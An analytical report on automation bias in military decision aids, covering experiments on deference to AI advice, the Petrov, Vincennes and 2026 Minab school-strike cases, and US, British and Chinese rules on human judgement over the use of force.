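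Even random advice seems to have improved some people's decisions. Horowitz and Kahn looked at respondents who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer because of the algorithm. About half of the changes were corrections among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Random advice could not have shown them which answers to change, so seeing a different answer probably made them think again.

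Aids that are usually right should help more. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) discusses a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people working with AI can outperform people working alone. But *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) points to research in which such teams did worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI, would have done alone. If the machine is better than the officer, some of the officer's corrections will be mistakes.

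An aid can also do harm without giving bad advice. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a simulation of naval air defence in which 51 people classified aircraft and defended their ship. Some had an extra tool for noticing changes on the screen. Enemy aircraft hit the ships of those who had it more often, and they reported a heavier workload, probably because the tool was one more thing to watch. The tool made no significant difference to how accurately they classified aircraft, so an evaluation that scored only classification would have missed the harm.

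### Four ways to lose judgement

Deference has the strongest experimental support. Users assume that the aid has information they lack, and those who are unsure accept its answer. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who reversed their answers were initially 49 per cent confident on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. A good record makes deference more likely, because checking seems pointless after a long run of correct answers. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews in the DASH-3 planning trials also came to trust their tools more as they used them, which is reasonable with a good tool but may leave them less prepared for its first serious mistake.

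Anchoring is a different process, in which people start from the first figure or plan they see and adjust it too little, even if they don't trust its source. Psychologists have shown this many times in other settings. In the aircraft and missile experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice, so if anything they may have anchored on their own answers. A staff that opens a planning tool and finds three courses of action sees the advice first. The participants in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) also saw an AI's recommendation first, but their mistakes could have come from deference as easily as from anchoring. The claim that command staffs anchor on a tool's suggestions therefore rests on analogy with other settings.

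A faster tool can also leave less time to check each recommendation, because it produces more of them and commanders come to expect more decisions per hour. One officer, for example, described spending 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's suspects. The experimental support is partial. Respondents in the nine-country survey switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter times with better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

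Loss of skill through disuse would take longest to appear. Officers who let software read the situation get less practice at reading it themselves, and eventually cannot tell when the software is wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that this will erode what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. Their argument is plausible because most skills fade without practice, but they offer no experiment on commanders. They also say that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong, which is far above the cadets' 8 per cent. Holbrook's participants did give way about 60 per cent of the time, but they had no way to show that the robot was wrong.

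The nearest experimental evidence on skill loss is about people learning an AI's errors, not forgetting how to do the work. Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and extended them to ambiguous cases. The participants had apparently learned the AI's faulty rule. This is worrying for a headquarters that plans to fall back on its staff when the software fails.

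### Advice about whose lives to save

All of these tasks had a right answer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a question of judgement. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, with four million deaths.

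After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers, and the robot adviser was about as persuasive as the human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original answer.

The advice contained no new facts, so the cadets changed their answers because it suggested a different way to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', not because it corrected a prediction. Some may have changed only because the researchers asked the same question three times. The study can't rule this out, because it had no group that answered again without advice. But if even part of the effect is real, a machine's advice can still influence the judgements that are left to people.

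### What officers say they trust

Experiments on serving officers have mostly measured attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, showing each one nine descriptions of a new military AI system and asking how much they trusted it. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

Trust averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Raising precision from moderate to the maximum increased trust by 0.11, and international regulation increased it by about 0.09 compared with none. The highest level of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31.

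Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, but a system that kills a thousand civilians can still be reliable. The officers' ratings therefore seem to measure approval at least as much as trust. The article also presents its results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario involved a new technology that Army forces use in a large war.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a second survey at the same colleges, which distinguished tactical from strategic decisions. Officers' trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight, than their trust in AI that was described neutrally. They were more willing to support tactical AI under machine oversight than to trust it. Such an officer might use a system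 because the army expects it, while privately doubting its output.

Younger people may be less wary of AI. Nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes took the first survey in November 2023, and they trusted the AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems that contributed more to the mission. None of these surveys recorded what anyone did when a machine gave them bad advice.

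### Evidence on remedies

One common proposal is to tell users how reliable the aid is. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they heard that testing was still under way. The advice was equally random under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting the label, though Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good calibration. A supplier that exaggerates its testing will mislead users who respond this way. None of these experiments tested the alternative of showing a probability for each case.

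Asking for the user's view first takes little effort and leaves a record of every disagreement. It clearly isn't enough, since Holbrook's participants had all committed to an answer before the robot gave its own. It may still be better than showing the machine's answer first, but none of these experiments compared the two orders.

Showing users rival explanations or recommendations might also help. *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, a review of how fields outside healthcare design decision aids, recommends letting users see several options at once. The timing may matter because cadets given the moral dilemma tended to follow whichever advice came last when they heard opposing advice in turn. Tossell and colleagues propose presenting the competing values together but have not tested this.

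According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, and the most effective designs make users verify the output for themselves. This checking takes time, so a headquarters that adopts such a design will lose some of the speed it wanted from the software.

### From short tasks to a command post

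These findings apply best to work that resembles the experiments, such as a junior operator's task of accepting or rejecting a label on a screen within a few seconds. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly low-ranking personnel do it. The findings are much weaker evidence about a commander and staff who spend a day deciding what to do about the vehicles in the valley. A staff has more time and knowledge, and its members can challenge one another. They also see the results of some of their decisions, unlike Holbrook's participants, who never learned whether they had been right. These differences should reduce blind deference, but fatigue, fear, an enemy who tampers with the data, or a commander known to like the software may increase it.

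A unit's procedures can matter more than an operator's psychology. In 2003, failures involving the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both an error in the system and an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. An operator who knows how far to trust the machine can do little if the unit's orders are to rely on it, and tests of individuals will not reveal this problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams instead and including their standing procedures in the experiment.

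## Three incidents: Petrov, the Vincennes and Minab

Participants in experiments know that nobody will die if they follow bad advice. In three real incidents, from 1983, 1988 and 2026, officers had to decide whether to act on computer data about an enemy, and two of those decisions killed well over a hundred civilians each. Enough is known about all three to trace the information from its source to the decision and ask where somebody could have corrected a mistake.

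### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites monitored American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch. The system reported one missile, then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The accepted explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

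Petrov explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013. An American first strike would aim to destroy as many Soviet missiles as possible before they could launch, so he expected hundreds of missiles and could not see why anyone would send five. He was an engineer who knew the satellite system, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Operators watching the satellite images had not seen a missile. Radar operators also reported nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because ground radars cannot detect missiles below the horizon, and real ones would have taken many minutes to rise above it.

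This is a clear case of abduction. A report of only five missiles was surprising, and a fault in the satellite system explained it better than an attack did. Petrov could infer a fault without knowing that it involved sunlight. But his reasoning depended on a belief about American strategy that could have been wrong. Soviet leaders were worried about a small, fast strike on their command posts by the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks would have had a reason to start with one.

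Petrov also said that he had put the chances of a real attack at about 50–50. If so, he reported a false alarm with much more confidence than he felt, and the evidence alone did not settle what he should report. By the threshold formula from the air-defence case, someone who thinks the chances are even should dismiss a warning only if confirming a false one would be worse than dismissing a real one. That was a reasonable view in his position. The radars would still pick up a real attack that he had wrongly dismissed, although the leadership would have lost some of its time to respond. If he confirmed a false warning, the leadership might have acted before the radars could show that he was wrong.

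People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. He told Hoffman that the system had already sent its alert to the General Staff automatically, because several launches had come so close together. He could advise against believing the alert but could not stop it. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has also argued that Soviet leaders would have waited for other evidence. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, called the incident the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war. The dispute is hard to settle because the public story rests largely on the memories of Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, who first described it in the 1990s.

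A second, independent sensor would have exposed the mistake. All five reported launches came from the same satellite system, and the same sunlight could produce all of them, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence. Soviet engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit. They could also have written Petrov's main reason into the software as a rule that flags any very small attack as doubtful, but somebody had to think of that rule first.

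### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapons-control system. According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight. It was passing about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots when the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Several crew members told investigators that it had been thousands of feet lower, descending towards the ship at about 450 knots.

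The crew's first mistake was identifying the airliner as a military aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar signal with a code. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner was sending Mode III, but one operator briefly saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. According to Fogarty, the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

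After that report, some of the crew were convinced that an F-14 was approaching, and one began to call out that it was descending. Fogarty attributed this to stress and "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". An officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. A petty officer looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and the ship's clocks were not set to Iranian time.

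A calculation with invented figures shows how much the altitude could matter. Suppose the captain thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is attacking, and that 80 per cent of attackers would be descending at this point, compared with 1 per cent of airliners that have just taken off. By Bayes' rule, a report that the aircraft is descending raises the chance of an attack to 97 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.247). A report that it is climbing lowers the chance to 8 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.753). The two hypothetical captains in the air-defence case, with firing thresholds of 75 and 33 per cent, would both have fired on the first report and held fire on the second.

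Nobody on the Vincennes made this calculation. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought nobody could say for certain how much the altitude influenced Rogers. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also knew that the aircraft had not answered the ship's warnings. The ship had sent seven of these on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and three on the civilian distress frequency.

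The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Their captain, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not using an attack radar and the F-14 was designed mainly to fight other aircraft. This suggests that people could read the data correctly that morning, although Carlson was not in the middle of a gun battle.

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and the incident is often blamed on human error, but the system did not make the correct information easy to see. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to read its altitude on a small separate screen and compare it with an earlier figure. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but he also recommended looking at ways to show the trend on the large displays. Later analysts noticed that the system had also changed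 the airliner's track number early in the flight, then given the old number to an American aircraft far away, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

A program could easily have worked out that the airliner was climbing by subtracting one altitude reading from a later one. But letting a program make the whole decision might not have saved the airliner. If the ship's officers had set Aegis to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings, Aegis would have fired too. The result would have depended on whether the person who wrote the rule had included altitude.

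Rogers also had recent reasons to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire in its own defence. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to encourage captains to act earlier. According to intelligence reports, Iran had also moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The investigation has limits, since officers were judging fellow officers and the published version left out a good deal. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters during the battle, contrary to the impression the US government had given.

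### What the Maven Smart System does

Petrov and Rogers had minutes to interpret a changing situation. But the school building in Minab had stood for years, and the argument about it concerns how an army keeps and uses a list of targets. Much of that argument is about the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the United States used to plan its strikes on Iran.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike a target, then generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer can go from finding a target to ordering a strike by clicking on a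 single screen. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Maven began in 2017 as a project that used machine learning to sort through drone footage. It now combines most types of decision aid a headquarters might use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Since late 2024 it has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents quickly, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

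According to the best-known figure for Maven, a targeting cell of 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did the work of 2,000. The comparison is loose because the 2,000 were fighting in Iraq in 2003, while much of the corps's experience with Maven came from exercises. A 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco added that the corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Shared among 20 people, that would be 50 decisions each, or one every 72 seconds. Many would be quick decisions to ignore something harmless, but 72 seconds is too short to find out that a building has become a school since its file was written, unless the software flags the change.

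### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, published on 11 March, gives the fullest early account of how the strike may have happened. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017.

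The American record was apparently out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for updating its entry. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on file as a factory and that the military had approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot on the target list in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. Better navigation could keep a missile from hitting the wrong building, but it could not correct a mistaken record. The preliminary inquiry supports the first account. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which cites the New York Times, says officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

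An analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have turned from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 senators dated 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Other people reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. In another letter, one of the same senators asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such doubts and why the school stayed on the list (Kaine, 2026).

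CNN reported in July that, shortly before the war, commanders had also received general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, quotes CNN's sources as saying that it "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site. That may be the same tool in which the analyst left the note. Two of CNN's three sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets.

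Analysts could have checked at least the first day's targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. At half an hour each (an invented figure), checking 1,000 records against recent images would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists. The full list was longer, and one of the Washington Post's sources thought the volume could have overwhelmed the staff, but they could still have started with the oldest records.

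The definition of a target was hardly in dispute in this case. Military experts told Albergotti that the United States would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command, later said the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported in May. But experts told the Washington Post that a school does not become a military objective by being next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, or even inside one. So the mistake was about whether the site was a school, which anyone could have looked up. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

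### Whether AI was to blame

American officials said early on that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who studied satellite photographs and compiled target lists over many years. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

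Other reports give AI a larger role. The Washington Post says Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance during the planning. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor mentions reports of "an over-reliance on AI" alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

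These accounts conflict less than they appear to. People wrote the record and failed to correct it. Maven may then have placed that old record near the top of a new target list, with new coordinates and a priority. If so, the software did not invent the target, but it could have made a doubtful entry look recently checked. The published evidence doesn't establish this. Human Rights Watch's account says officers created the coordinates, while the Washington Post's account of the planning says Maven issued them, and neither shows what anyone saw on a screen when they approved the school as a target.

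AI may also have contributed indirectly by making a faster campaign possible. According to a White House count cited by Klare, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Commanders who can plan that many strikes need that many approved targets, which creates pressure to use old ones. But governments have rushed into wars with old target lists before. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because its databases did not have the embassy's current address. Political and military leaders also chose the speed of the Iran campaign.

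Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and read far more public information than analysts can. This is probably right about what the software can do, but human reviewers were supposed to look at each target in the last day or two and send anything odd for image comparison. The software would have examined the site only if a reviewer was already suspicious, and a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to be. It would have been better to run the comparison on every target and send people the ones that had changed.

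Even that would have helped only if the result reached the people choosing targets. An analyst had noticed the school and a surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but neither discovery got into the database. A better detector might just have added another unread note. A very simple program, with no machine learning and no understanding of what a school is, could have blocked any target whose record nobody had checked for two years. It would also have had to be difficult to override, because the existing alerts were evidently easy to ignore.

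*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions that involve AI. The Minab incident supports their view, though automation bias may have had little to do with it. The final approver depended on a database entry, which even an officer with a healthy distrust of AI could have trusted completely.

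### The missing report and the death toll

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources because the United States has not published its own. In March it opened a formal inquiry into how the mistake had happened. Lonsdorf (2026) reported at the time that US responsibility was no longer in question. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

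President Trump has denied or doubted American responsibility several times. The Associated Press quoted him as saying "I don't think it was us" in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026). He later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Washington Post reporters found a video of a missile hitting a building near the school, and eight munitions experts identified the missile as an American Tomahawk. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

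Even the number of dead is uncertain.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| O'Connor, November | 156 civilians, including 120 children |
| NPR, March | At least 165 civilians |
| Senators' letter, July | At least 175 people, including about 120 children |
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN in July | 168 children and 14 adults |

The NPR figure comes from *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The totals range from 156 to 182, and the counts of children differ even more, from about 120 to 168. Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 deaths. Some of the gap may come from counting on different dates. Airwars has recorded victims' names and ages from public information, and counts more than 100 schoolchildren among the dead (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The Associated Press could not establish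 a complete list of victims, or how many munitions hit the school. The time of the strike is also unclear. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 in the morning, but a father who lost two sons there told the Washington Post that he had arrived at about 11:20, before the first explosion.

### What the three have in common

| | Petrov | Vincennes | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | Five missile launches | An aircraft that was climbing | A military building, with alerts that the intelligence was old |
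| Whether it was right | No | Yes, for altitude and speed | The entry was about ten years out of date, but the alerts were right |
| Who interpreted it | One duty officer, then his superiors | The ship's crew and captain | Analysts, reviewers and commanders over many years |
| Time available | Minutes | Less than four minutes | Years, then weeks of planning |
| What could have corrected the error | A different kind of sensor | A display of the change in altitude | A link from the analyst's note to the database, or a block on old records |

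People who want to keep humans in charge often cite Petrov, and people who want more automation can cite the Vincennes. Petrov overruled his computer and was right, while the crew of the Vincennes contradicted theirs and were wrong, so neither "trust the machine" nor "trust the officer" would have worked in both cases. At Minab, the choice between the two rules is itself unclear, because the entry and the alerts warning about it both came from the Pentagon's own systems, and an officer who trusted the alerts would have distrusted the entry.

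In all three incidents, repetition could be mistaken for confirmation. The five launches reported by Petrov's satellite system were no stronger evidence than one, because they shared a cause. On the Vincennes, several people heard the same call that the aircraft was descending, but repeating it added no evidence unless the speaker had taken a new reading. At Minab, each new review made the target look better established, although a reviewer who only rereads the file cannot find an error in it. Software could help by showing where each piece of evidence came from, so that five reports from one source count as one.

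The Vincennes and Minab incidents also show that correct information does not help unless it reaches the person who decides. Carlson's view that the aircraft was harmless never changed what Rogers did, and the analyst's 2019 note never changed the target list. A better model of enemy behaviour would not have fixed either of these communication failures. Petrov, by contrast, had to interpret a report that was false from the start. His case is the only one of the three that clearly depended on the sort of reasoning that Hunter and Bowen think machines lack.

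### Why incidents cannot give error rates

Counting incidents like these can't show whether people or machines make mistakes more often, because an error rate depends on the total numbers of errors and decisions, and famous incidents are only some of the errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make a million targeting decisions and get one in 10,000 disastrously wrong, while machines make 10,000 and get one in 1,000 disastrously wrong. People will have caused 100 disasters and machines 10. If journalists uncover a tenth of each, the public will know of ten human disasters and one machine disaster. People will seem more dangerous, although the machines' error rate is ten times as high.

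Official reports sometimes count the cases that did not become incidents. A 1980 report to the US Senate counted about 3,700 minor alarms in the American missile-warning system over 18 months, and staff had dismissed nearly all of them as routine. Petrov's decision was more frightening, but these alarms show how often people reject false warnings without anyone hearing about it. Fogarty's report noted that American ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the Vincennes fired, and that only two of those aircraft were airliners. Crews who challenged an aircraft were used to being right that it was military. The count omits aircraft that nobody challenged, and a month in which no ship fired on an airliner cannot show how rare that mistake is.

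It would be meaningless to calculate an error rate for the Iran campaign by dividing one school by 13,000 targets, which gives less than 0.01 per cent. Nobody has published a check of the other targets, and news organisations have reported damage to other civilian sites. Some mistakes may also never come to light. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that was wrongly listed as a weapons factory, the error may go unnoticed because nobody was killed.

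The outcome also affects which incidents people remember. If the aircraft near the Vincennes had been an attacking F-14, Rogers might have been praised for the same reasoning and the same misread altitude. If one of Petrov's colleagues had passed on the warning and the General Staff had waited for the radars, few people would know about the incident. The captain of the Stark made the opposite mistake from Rogers by not firing, and anyone who studied only his case would conclude that captains should fire sooner.

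Even counting human and machine mistakes separately is difficult, because each error has to be assigned to one or the other. The Vincennes crew misreported the altitude, but the display made it hard to follow. The Minab entry was a human error kept in a database, and Maven may have moved it up a list.

Useful rates would come from checking a random sample of decisions, including those that seemed to go well, and recording what the software recommended and what people did with it. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without assessing operations afterwards, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". The US military already has a three-stage procedure for assessing strikes. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that analysts finished the first two stages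 for Minab within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. One official said the formal investigation had replaced this stage, while another source told Cohen that both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews from that investigation to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

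## Rules and proposals for dividing decisions between commanders and machines

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy on human judgement over the use of force. It would have done little to prevent the strike on the school in Minab, because it covers weapons and the mistake began in a database. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive.

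### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them, so a person does not have to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every case. On that view, people exercise judgement mainly by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

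Some flexibility is sensible, since the supervision that suits a drone searching for tanks would make a ship's missile defence useless. But Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had copied the phrase from its 2012 policy without clarifying it. An officer could not tell from the phrase whether 20 seconds spent considering a target is enough.

The more specific requirements are stricter. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or obtain further input. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent.

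Under the directive, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the individual target or a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. An officer could therefore pick out the vehicles in the contested valley and let the weapon decide when to fire at each one, but if the officer told it to find and attack any tank of that model, the stricter rules for autonomous weapons would apply. A substantial change to an approved weapon's intended targets also requires a new review. A similar rule for decision aids would have made it much harder for officers using Lavender to widen the category of "operative".

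The Department of Defense directive applies only to weapons, so it covers software that points out or ranks targets as part of a weapon, but apparently not a separate program, such as Maven, that does the same work for a headquarters. The department's 2020 principles on AI ethics are broader and require appropriate judgement and care in using any AI, but they do not set up a review like the directive's.

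The update may change some of this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a limited revision and points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum behind the update calls for controllable systems and clear accountability under the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this leaves accountability with the military instead of outside regulators. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid rewrite could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what the department would do if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law containing the phrase "appropriate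 levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the draft became law, the department could no longer drop the phrase on its own.

### The British and Chinese positions

The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's 2022 wording is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits, so in practice the policy is close to the American one. The British rules differ more in coverage, because the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI (JSP 936) apply to AI throughout British defence, including decision aids.

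In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China divided these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can teach itself to do things that people did not expect. The paper seems to imply that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If so, a ban would prohibit almost nothing that an army would want. The standard for an acceptable weapon is more demanding, because the weapon must stay under human control and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

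An earlier Chinese paper, from 2021, discusses military AI in general, but its demand for human control, like the later paper's, refers to weapon systems. Only its broader principles would cover software that assessed an enemy's intentions for a Chinese general. Both papers are diplomatic statements, and China publishes little about the rules its own officers follow. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement also does not specify how far a leader may rely on a machine's advice.

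### CSET's criteria for decision aids

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) deals specifically with decision aids. It says commanders should consider how clearly a system's task is defined, whether its data suit the situation, and how people will use its output. Pfaff cites the report when he warns that AI can distort a staff's understanding if the model is brittle, the data are biased, or the staff treats a probability as a certainty.

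A commander can check all of these criteria before an operation. For example, the staff can find out whether a tool that recognises missile launchers was trained on images of this enemy's launchers in snow. The criteria do not produce a score, though, so a commander still has to decide what to do with a tool that has a clear task but little relevant data. Whether a task seems clear also depends on how the commander describes it. Lavender's task looks clear if it was to give each person a number from 1 to 100, but not if it was to find "operatives", because the people who built and used it disagreed about whom that word covered.

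### Why Pfaff distrusts past reliability

People usually trust a tool because it has worked before. Pfaff discusses a formal version of this idea, called computational reliabilism, which relies on four kinds of evidence: tests of the model's correctness, its performance across varied conditions, its record in use, and expert opinion. He accepts this approach for image classifiers because an operator can check their labels against the picture.

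Pfaff thinks it fails for forecasts of what an enemy intends. Nobody can check such a forecast when it is needed, and often nobody can check it later. Suppose a staff expects an attack in the valley, the commander sends reinforcements, and the enemy vehicles leave. The enemy may have given up a real attack, or it may have used a feint to draw the reinforcements away from somewhere else. Pfaff adds that past performance gives little information about new situations, and that a correct output may still be useless to a commander.

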